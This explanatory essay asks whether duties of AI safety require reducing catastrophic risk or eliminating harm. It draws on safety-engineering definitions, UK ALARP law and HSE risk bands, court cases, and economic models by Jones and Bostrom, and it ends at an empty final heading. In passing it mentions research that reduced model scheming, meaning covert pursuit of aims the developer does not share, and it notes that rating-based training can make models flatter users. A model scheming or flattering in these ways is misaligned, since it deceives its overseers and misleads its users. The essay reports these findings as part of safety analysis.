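# Should AI safety obligations require reducing risk or eliminating harm?

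## What a duty of safety can demand

People who build a dangerous technology, or who permit others to build it, owe some duty of safety to those it could hurt. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether that duty requires only lowering the risk to an acceptable level or making the harm impossible. Under the stricter version, if nobody knows how to make the harm impossible, the technology must not be built.

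Suppose a developer releases four AI models a year, and each release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse or permanent disempowerment of a society. A safeguard would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000 per release. This would lower the combined chance from the four releases from about 1 in 2,500 a year to about 1 in 25,000. The disagreement is over whether a developer that installs the safeguard has done what safety requires, or still owes something to the people who live with the remaining risk.

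### Harm, hazard and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) is a guide from two international standards bodies for the committees that write technical standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Debates about AI often add other losses, such as a lasting loss of freedom. In the case above, the harm is the catastrophe, if it happens. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a model's ability to help a malicious user make a biological weapon. The hazard exists as soon as the model has the ability, even if nobody ever asks for that help.

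Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and analysts often multiply the two. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, each release carries 100 expected deaths without the safeguard and 10 with it. These figures are useful for comparison, but neither is a possible death toll. Either nobody dies or a million people do, and the safeguard doesn't help the victims if the catastrophe happens anyway.

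The 1 in 100,000 risk that remains with the safeguard in place is called the residual risk. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) stress that the term refers to the potential for harm that remains after precautions, not the damage left over once something has gone wrong. For advanced AI, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recommend in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a named "risk owner" either accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it, and that the developer document what it has done.

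A risk factor is a condition that makes a harm more likely or worse without being the harm itself, such as poor security around a model. Developers mostly work on risk factors because they can measure these, unlike catastrophes that have not happened. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to reason about written safety rules before acting. The rate of scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer does not share, fell from over 10% to under 1%. That is at least a tenfold fall, like the one in the invented case, but the chance of a catastrophe need not have fallen by the same proportion.

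Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the original risk of 1 in 10,000 has two sources, with misuse by customers contributing 6 in 100,000 and theft of the model contributing 4 in 100,000. A filter that stops nine misuses in ten cuts the contribution from misuse to 0.6 in 100,000 but does nothing about theft, so the total falls to 4.6 in 100,000. A 90% improvement in the risk factor therefore reduces the risk by 54%.

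Protection can also lead people to take more risks. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. Similarly, if the safeguard made a developer confident enough to release forty models a year instead of four, the yearly chance of catastrophe would return to about 1 in 2,500. A measure against one danger can also increase another, which is why ISO/IEC warn standards committees to check for this. For instance, training a model on human ratings can make it less likely to produce harmful answers but more likely to flatter its users. Feakins and colleagues think a risk owner might knowingly accept that trade-off.

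### Four things "eliminate" can mean

A duty to eliminate harm can mean at least four things, and a developer can satisfy one while failing the others.

If eliminating a harm means only that the harm never occurs, a developer can succeed by luck. A developer that ignores the safeguard still has a 99.96% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe, and if it does, its record will look exactly like a careful competitor's. No one can confirm that the harm never occurs until the last of the models is out of use.

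Engineers more often take elimination to mean removing the hazard. Hansson's examples of such inherently safe design are replacing a dangerous substance with a less dangerous one instead of sealing it in, and building with fireproof materials instead of using flammable ones and keeping the temperature low. ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design above guards, and guards above instructions to users, because even good guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. The AI counterpart would be a model that never acquired the dangerous skill, rather than one that has it but refuses to use it. Removing one hazard still leaves any others in place.

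A harm can also become physically impossible while the hazard remains. Replacing a level crossing with a road bridge leaves the trains as heavy and fast as before, but cars can no longer collide with them at the crossing. For an AI system, an equivalent guarantee would have to come from limits on what the system can access, since training it to behave well makes bad behaviour rarer without ruling it out. Nuclear regulators use a weaker standard, "practical elimination", which is met if an accident is either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely.

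Finally, the developer can decline the activity. It can withhold a trained model, though thieves could still steal it, or it can refrain from training the model at all. Abstaining is the only kind of elimination that is always within a developer's power. But the world then loses whatever good the model would have done, and a competitor may soon release something similar.

Arguments about elimination often shift between these senses. Critics who call elimination impossible usually mean removing hazards, or mean that it is physically impossible. Defenders can reply that it is always possible not to build the system. Both may be right, in which case they disagree about whether the danger justifies what would be lost by not building it.

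### Conduct and result

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of duty. An obligation of conduct is a duty to take proper care, and a person can meet it even if harm follows. An obligation of result is a duty to bring about or prevent a particular outcome, and a person who fails to do so is in breach. The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, applied this distinction in its 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate change obligations.

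The court treated the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment as one of conduct. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, but it doesn't have to succeed in all circumstances. Other duties in the same field concern results. Under the UN's framework convention on climate change, states must publish inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions, and a state that publishes none has failed in its duty, whatever its excuse. The same treaty requires only best efforts to cooperate on technologies that lower emissions.

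A duty to reduce risk can be a duty of result, such as keeping the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 per release. A duty of conduct can aim at eliminating harm, for example by requiring a developer to use every available means to remove the hazard. The International Court of Justice observed that some obligations have features of both types and that neither type is automatically more demanding. Publishing an inventory is a duty of result, but it is less work than doing everything in one's power, which is a duty of conduct. The court added that a state cannot fulfill a duty to adopt climate policies with a policy that exists only on paper, because the measures must be able to achieve their goal.

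A duty of conduct can be demanding. According to the court, the required care rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and can rise further as science advances. States must seek out the information they need to assess a danger, and use readily available technology that would deal with a risk. They must also consider the cumulative effect of activities that would be insignificant on their own.

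By the same reasoning, the developer with the unused safeguard would be in breach even in a year when nothing went wrong, and it could not defend itself by pointing out that each release, taken alone, was almost certainly harmless. This is only an analogy, since the opinion is advisory and concerns states and the climate. It also has the uncomfortable implication that a developer could do everything possible, still cause a catastrophe, and have breached nothing. That is easier to accept for an oil spill than for a disaster that no one would survive to learn from.

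Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about whether a person's duty depends on what will happen or on what the person could foresee. If it depends on what actually happens, a developer that skipped the safeguard and caused no harm did nothing wrong. This view has some intuitive support, though it sounds odd. When a late test shows that a patient is allergic to a drug, the doctor will normally think the test revealed what the right treatment was all along.

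A much-discussed example, however, suggests that a duty should not depend on actual outcomes. A doctor has three drugs. One will certainly bring partial relief. Of the other two, one would cure the patient and the other would kill, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Surely the doctor ought to give the drug that brings partial relief, despite knowing that one of the others would turn out better. An outcome-based duty gives the doctor no usable guidance here, and the developer is in a similar position before every release.

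Foreseeability also limits blame. In a 2004 article on environmental risks in *Environmental Values*, the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli formulated a widely accepted condition for what Ekeli calls subjective responsibility: people bear it for an act only if they could foresee that the act's consequences can harm others. Foreseeing that harm is possible is enough, so a developer that estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe meets the condition even though it doesn't expect one. The condition does not apply to objective responsibility, which morality and law treat separately.

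Harms that nobody anticipated are more difficult. Hansson points out that bridge designers answer for a collapse, but traditionally not for people who dive from the bridge or commit crimes in its dark corners. Designers can often solve problems that later users cannot, which supports giving them wide responsibility, but they cannot predict every use. ISO/IEC take a middle course by requiring attention to misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. A duty to investigate, like the one the court placed on states, extends responsibility further, because a developer can no longer plead ignorance of a danger it never looked for.

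### What "safe" means

The same disagreement appears in definitions of safety. Some writers on aviation have equated safety with the absence of accidents. The usual engineering definition is looser. The first edition of the ISO/IEC guide defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. The 2014 edition defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, and ties the tolerable level of risk to the current values of society. By this definition, the public is mistaken if it thinks a safe product protects against all hazards. The guide advises committees to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" so that nobody takes the name as a promise of complete protection.

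*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) proposes defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli places this in a tradition whose classic source is William Lowrance's 1976 book *Of Acceptable Risk*, and favors it because people can rarely avoid harm completely when they use complex technology. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on whom one asks and what else is at stake, so Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in deciding.

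Everyday speech gives the looser definition some support. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that people often use "safe" in the comparative, and took this as evidence against an all-or-nothing reading. The evidence is suggestive at best, because people also call one glass emptier than another even though an empty glass has nothing in it.

A more serious problem is that acceptability depends on benefits, while safety does not seem to. Suppose one of the developer's models would speed up cancer research and another would only write advertisements, and each carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Many people would accept the risk more readily for the cancer research model, but it would be strange to call that model safer.

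Safety also depends on how much is known about the risk. In the thesis *Safety and decision-making* (2006), the philosopher Niklas Möller included uncertainty in the concept of safety. Two developers may both estimate a risk of 1 in 100,000, but if one has done years of testing and the other is guessing, only the first has much basis for claiming safety. Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in the same year that safety is therefore more than the opposite of risk. Hansson gives the example of a supposedly unsinkable ship. Calculations show that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save, but a good engineer still fits them because the calculations may be wrong.

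Choosing a definition does not settle what developers must do. Someone who accepts no chance of human extinction can adopt the ISO/IEC wording and still demand elimination. Van Lier and colleagues argue that nobody can fully prevent AI systems from acting against human values, but they deny that a low probability makes a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. They compare the task to building a playground, where some children will fall, so the builders avoid great heights and hard ground. That works because the builders can make the likely falls mild, whereas the safeguard in the developer's case lowers the probability of the catastrophe without reducing its severity.

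There are five competing views of the developer's duty. The first is that the developer must reduce the risk to a tolerable level and keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce it further. The second is that the acceptable level depends on the expected benefits, so a 1 in 100,000 risk may be justified for one model but not for another. The third is that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, which benefits to other people do not simply outweigh. The fourth is that the developer must eliminate the harm, if necessary by not building the model. The fifth is that ordinary trade-offs are acceptable for ordinary dangers, but catastrophic or irreversible harms require a stricter rule.

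## The view that risk should be reduced until what remains is tolerable

Most safety regulators think that people who run something dangerous must reduce the risk to a tolerable level and keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce it further. Their premise is that nothing useful is free of risk. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, gave the example of electricity in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Each person in Britain has about a one in a million chance of being killed by electricity each year. But electricity also heats homes and runs life support machines, and it saves many more people than it kills. A regulator that insisted on no risk would have to ban it, and more people would die.

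HSE also argues that a law requiring absolute safety would be a bad law, because nobody can guarantee absolute safety and so nobody could obey the law.

Simpler rules have problems too. If everyone has an unconditional right to a fixed level of protection, regulators tend to plan for unrealistic worst cases. If regulators only weigh costs against benefits, there is no limit on the risk that one person may have to bear. And if every company must use the best available technology, furniture makers will need the same clean rooms as medicines factories. HSE therefore combines the three rules. It sets a fixed limit for the worst risks, weighs costs against benefits below that limit, and requires good practice everywhere as a minimum.

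The duty also includes justifying the risk that remains. In several industries the operator does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins and colleagues trace the practice to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies. They complain that AI researchers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence of their safety.

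### *Edwards* and gross disproportion

In Britain, the duty is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Its meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a miner died in the collapse of an underground roadway. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner in breach could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to comply. The Coal Board lost because it had not proved this.

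Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which lets a company stop once an extra pound buys less than a pound's worth of safety. Under ALARP the company must spend well past that point and prove that it has done enough. HSE tells its inspectors to ignore whether a particular company can afford a precaution, since otherwise poorer companies could run more dangerous plants. If several precautions pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and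 nearly as good. It also cannot use a calculation to excuse itself from established good practice.

No court has said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. HSE has no formula either, but its nuclear inspectors start from figures it gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in the 1980s. Under those figures, a company could refuse a precaution that protected workers only if it cost more than three times its benefits. For members of the public, the factor was two if the risk was low and ten if it was high.

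HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the test to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values preventing one death at £1,336,800, in 2003 prices, and preventing injuries at lower amounts. Given the chance of an explosion over the plant's life, eliminating the danger is worth £9,283. The company might have to spend up to about £93,000, which is ten times that benefit, the highest multiple HSE thinks likely here.

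The sum is this low for 20 lives because the chance that the plant will ever explode is only 1 in 4,000. £93,000 spent on preventing a more probable accident would save more people.

### The three bands

ALARP alone would let a company keep running a very dangerous process if every improvement were ruinously expensive. HSE deals with this by sorting risks into three bands. It developed the approach for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other industries.

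In the top band, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. This band starts at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have to bear a risk for the benefit of society as a whole. The company must change the activity or stop it, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue, such as a rescue by the emergency services.

At the other end, HSE regards an annual risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Inspectors will not usually ask for more, although the company must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

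Risks between these levels are tolerable provided the company has assessed them properly, has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable, and reviews them from time to time. Unlike ISO/IEC, HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk because they want some benefit and believe that someone is controlling the risk properly, but they are not necessarily content with it.

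HSE describes the figures as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, for example, the annual risk of death for British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000. Bans are rare, but in 1967 Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises so easily that companies could not reliably control workers' exposure to it. Someone who holds this view can therefore demand elimination, but only after concluding that control will not work.

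HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once, and regulators of nuclear power and aviation have their own figures.

| Event | Limit or target |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker (UK) | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public from an imposed risk (UK) | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site (UK) | 1 in 5,000 a year |
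| Accident killing 100 or more people at a nuclear site (UK) | 1 in 100,000 a year, with an aim of 1 in 10 million |
| Severe damage to a reactor core (international guidance) | 1 in 10,000 a year for existing reactors, 1 in 100,000 for new ones |
| Any one system failure that would bring down an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour |

The aviation figure covers a single type of failure during a single hour, so it is less strict than it looks beside the others. When regulators chose it, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred types of failure that could cause one, and divided the allowance equally among them. An aircraft that flies 3,000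 hours a year with all hundred at the limit has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of a fatal system failure that year. The developer with the safeguard has a lower yearly chance of catastrophe, 1 in 25,000, but its catastrophe would kill far more people than a plane crash.

### Two court cases

European and American judges have both considered whether a duty of safety requires more than this.

In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), the European Commission argued that British law required too little of employers. A 1989 European directive gives employers a duty to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work. It lets countries excuse employers only for events that were unforeseeable and beyond their control, or that they could not have avoided even with all due care. The British statute requires employers to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Commission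 objected that this also excuses them on grounds of cost. The Commission accepted that an employer could decide a risk was too small to need precautions, but argued that the employer should remain responsible if someone was hurt, which would have made safety an obligation of result.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007. It held that the directive did not require countries to make employers liable without fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording failed to meet the directive's requirements. The judgment settled one legal challenge to ALARP, but it doesn't establish that gross disproportion is the right test of what employers morally owe their workers, because the court decided only what the directive required.

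The American case concerned benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise. It therefore cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, which it considered the lowest feasible level. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five, said that a safe workplace need not be risk-free, since many everyday activities, such as driving, carry some risk without being regarded as unsafe. Before acting, the agency had to show a significant risk. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one in 1,000 chance of death from regularly inhaling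 petrol vapour might well be.

The decision supports the view that safety permits some risk, but it differs from *Edwards* on who must prove what. A British company has to show that a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate, while the American agency first had to show that the danger was significant. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that workers would bear the consequences when the science was uncertain. Because an AI catastrophe has never happened, the burden of proof could decide the dispute. A regulator may never be able to act if it must prove that the risk is significant, while a developer required to prove that it has done enough may never be able to release anything.

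American law is also stricter in one respect. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that once the agency has found a significant risk from a toxic substance, it must reduce the risk as far as feasible. The agency does not have to show that the benefits justify the cost.

### Pricing the developer's safeguard

Suppose the developer's catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. The safeguard cuts the chance of it from 1 in 10,000 per release to 1 in 100,000, a reduction of 9 in 100,000, which saves 0.9 statistical lives per release. At HSE's 2003 value, 0.9 lives are worth about £1.2 million. With a disproportion factor of ten, the developer might have to spend up to about £12 million per release. It must therefore install a safeguard that costs £5 million per release, but could probably refuse one that costs £50 million. The official value of a life had risen to £1.7 million by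 2012, which raises the ceiling in proportion.

If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the same safeguard saves 720,000 statistical lives per release. These are worth about £960 billion, and the factor of ten raises the ceiling to £9.6 trillion, roughly three times the UK's annual economic output. No safeguard a company could build would cost that much, so the developer could never refuse one because of its cost. Even when the risk is small, the rule requires a £10 million measure unless it reduces the chance of extinction by less than about 1 in 11 billion.

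For extinction risks, the requirement to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is hard to distinguish from a duty to do everything possible. ALARP is often considered a lenient standard, and it can be for ordinary dangers.

However, the price of a statistical life was not designed for this purpose. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to assessing government spending, says that it measures the value of small changes in the risk of death, not the value of a life. At HSE's price, a reduction of 9 in 100,000 in one person's risk is worth £120, so the calculation assumes that everyone on Earth would pay that much for the safeguard, though many people could not afford to. But even a tenth of the price would leave a ceiling of nearly £1 trillion per release. The price also leaves out everyone who might have lived later. HSE acknowledges that there is no agreed way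 to weigh the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations.

A developer can usually avoid the risk altogether by not releasing the model, which might cost much less than £9.6 trillion. But ALARP does not normally require this. HSE says that when a danger is essential to a business, it cannot reject the design to stop the business from going ahead, and has to ask how to make the design safer. It expects such cases to be rare, because there are usually several ways to achieve the same purpose. But a developer could argue that its whole purpose is to build a highly capable model, and that the capability is what makes the model dangerous. The release could then be stopped only if its risk fell in the unacceptable band, which depends on where someone has set the threshold.

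### Who draws the lines

The existing limits are largely based on what people in authority had already accepted. HSE chose 1 in 1,000 a year as the limit for workers because, according to the consultancy Risktec, it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already ran. The limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people comes from a study of the industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the reports, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged that the remaining risk was just tolerable. Neither case shows that the people at risk had agreed to the risk, or that they should have.

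Defenders reply that every view except a complete ban needs a limit on tolerable risk. They prefer a public limit to a private one because people can challenge a published figure and regulators can revise it. HSE also says it will consider a ban if society rejects a risk that experts think is under control. Britain's lead regulations, for example, have barred under-18s from certain jobs in smelting and battery making because of continuing public concern about employing them there.

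This reply is weaker for AI. The people of Canvey Island had a member of Parliament and a national regulator, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that have no say over the developer, and AI companies have written many of their risk thresholds themselves. HSE relies on good practice for most of its decisions, but good practice in AI is less settled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that there is no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most capable models, and that developers' new safety practices often do not fit established methods. HSE also warns that something every company in an industry does is not necessarily good practice. Someone who holds the view can fairly say that these problems are a reason to create a regulator, not to abandon the standard. Until a regulator exists, though, a risk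 may be called tolerable only because the developer accepts it.

Companies can also misuse these thresholds. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry handles them. One possible mistake is to apply the limit on a person's total risk to each danger separately. If ten developers each ran a 1 in 25,000 yearly chance of killing everyone, each would be below the public limit of 1 in 10,000, but their combined risk would be about 1 in 2,500, four times the limit.

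### Familiar risks as a yardstick

HSE defends its one-in-a-million line by comparing it with dangers people already live with. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in any one year is about 1 in 100, so an extra one in a million is very small. Traffic is another common comparison. Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026) gives 1,556 deaths on Britain's roads in 2025, or about 1 person in 43,000. If the developer's catastrophe would kill everyone, its safeguarded releases expose each person to a risk of 1 in 25,000 a year, which can seem almost ordinary because it is a little less than twice the risk from traffic.

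The comparison proves little. People put up with traffic because they need to travel, and governments keep trying to reduce the deaths, which suggests that they don't regard the present number as acceptable. The result also depends on how safe the roads are. When HSE published its tables in 2001, the annual risk of dying in a road accident was 1 in 16,800. The developer could have said then that its models were less dangerous than traffic, but road risk has since fallen, so it could not say so now even if its models were just as dangerous.

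HSE does not treat comparisons with familiar risks as decisive. In the late 1990s the average annual risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, inside the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, in danger. Such comparisons can show that a risk is small, but not whether it is fair to impose it.

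### Many deaths at once

According to HSE, society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each. HSE thinks companies should consider this when they judge whether the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate.

Some people find this aversion irrational, because ten deaths are equally bad whether they happen together or separately. Suppose a regulator can afford to prevent either one accident that would kill ten people or twelve accidents that would kill one person each. If it gives extra weight to deaths that happen together, it may prevent the single large accident, and two more people will die than if it had prevented the other twelve. HSE answers that a large accident does further harm, because people lose confidence in the arrangements that protect them. That harm is real, but it might be better to count it separately than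 to treat some victims' deaths as worse than others'. A stronger reply is that a community can recover from scattered deaths but may not be able to recover from losing most of its members at once.

In the developer's case, much depends on whether the regulator considers the risk to each person or the risk of the whole accident. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people somewhere in the world, an average person's chance of being one of them is only about 1 in 2 billion a year, even without the safeguard. That risk is broadly acceptable under the standard for individuals. But the chance of the catastrophe itself is 1 in 2,500 a year, twice HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50.

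The safeguard lowers the yearly chance to 1 in 25,000, which would meet the limit for an accident that kills 50 people, but this catastrophe would kill 10,000, or 200 times as many. If the limit tightens in proportion to deaths, it becomes one in a million a year, and the developer's risk is 40 times the limit. Proportional tightening gives no extra weight to large accidents, because the expected number of deaths at the limit stays the same. Dutch guidelines for industrial sites are stricter and cut the permitted frequency a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. Extended to 10,000 deaths, they would allow one such accident in 100 billion years.

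HSE designed its limit for major industrial sites and warns that it may not be valid for very different kinds of risk. The two standards give very different results for extinction. A 1 in 25,000 yearly chance that everyone dies gives each person a 1 in 25,000 risk, which falls in the tolerable band for individuals. The proportional limit for an accident with 8 billion deaths would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, which probably no one could verify. HSE recognises that some consequences may be too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood", so a regulator who takes this view could refuse to allow the activity. But HSE's figures do not define how bad a consequence has to be before that applies.

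## The view that acceptable risk depends on the expected benefits

HSE treats the worst risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Consequentialists, who judge an act by the good and harm it is likely to cause, see no reason for such a limit. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Reducing a risk to zero gets no extra weight in this calculation, and the effort it takes might do more good elsewhere.

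Delaying a model's release to make it safer also delays its benefits. Suppose a new model could cause a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive, but would also speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 lives a day. A safeguard that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 prevents 720,000 expected deaths, which justifies a delay of up to 72 days. Removing the remaining risk would prevent another 80,000 expected deaths, which justifies up to eight more days. If removing it would take a year, then on this view the developer should release the model and accept the risk.

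This view is sometimes stricter than ALARP. A model that only wrote advertisements would carry the same 80,000 expected deaths, even with the safeguard, but would bring very little benefit. A consequentialist would tell the developer not to release it, whereas ALARP does not normally let a regulator reject a whole business.

Scott Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?* (2023) gives a historical example of how refusing a technology can do great harm. Aaronson is a computer scientist who was then working on safety at OpenAI. In the 1970s and 1980s, campaigners against nuclear power were sure they were protecting the world. According to Aaronson, they made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel, which helped cause today's climate crisis. The example is less relevant to extinction risk, because no reactor accident could have killed everyone.

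### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the simplest version, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

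To compare the gain with the loss, Jones puts a dollar value on a year of life. The values that American economists put on preventing a death imply about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of losing a year of life is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10%, so people should use it. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times as much, because the expected loss then equals the gain. In general, they should stop when *v* = *g*/*δ*, where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction.

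How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under a common assumption called logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. In that case, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a 33% chance of extinction over that time. Economists often assume that extra consumption loses value faster, and they measure how fast with a number called γ (gamma), which is 1 in the logarithmic case. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, they should accept a 2% chance.

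The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the first year of using the AI costs 12% of consumption and adds only 10%, so nobody should use it at all.

In a second version, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting if AI brings either 10% growth or unlimited consumption, both when it also halves the death rate and when it doesn't.

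| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited consumption makes little difference in the lower two rows because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to that ceiling, so infinite wealth could add only the last seventh. Ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway, once later years are discounted. The other half is worth a risk of up to 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

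This ceiling does not apply to longer life, which is why halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk so much. A 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a tenth of the population pose the same risk to any one person, and the model treats them as equally bad. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it that way would lower the figures for acceptable risk. The model also leaves out the possibility of waiting until the AI is safer.

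The same reasoning can justify large spending on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Most of the paper's scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing AI risk, even if one gives no weight to future generations.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

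*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) focuses on the benefit of longer life. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for earlier work on human extinction and on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make, because everyone alive will otherwise die, and about 170,000 people do so every day.

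The paper first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching would increase life expectancy only if that chance were below 33%.

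Developers could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk is 20% at first and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by two percentage points. But in Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived an immediate launch. The gain from waiting only just exceeds the loss, and the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years. If it starts at 5%, the developers should launch at once.

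However, 1 in 40 is too high. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people face the same risk of death at every age, but most deaths come late in life. The paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 1 person in 130 each year. At that rate, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The best delay is probably somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still several years.

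A more detailed version keeps the high death rate but assumes that safety research will go fastest just after developers have built the system, when researchers can test it directly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concludes that, under these assumptions, the best plan is often to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

Bostrom does not offer these results as policy advice. A badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. His analysis also covers only the interests of people alive now.

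The simple version of Bostrom's argument ignores some ordinary preferences. It treats every extra year of life as equally valuable, so a coin toss between doubling one's remaining life and dying immediately counts as a fair bet. Bostrom admits that few people would take it. When the paper gives less weight to additional years, the optimal delays get longer, though not dramatically. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom also has no survey showing that people would accept a 20% chance.

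### The Faust parameter

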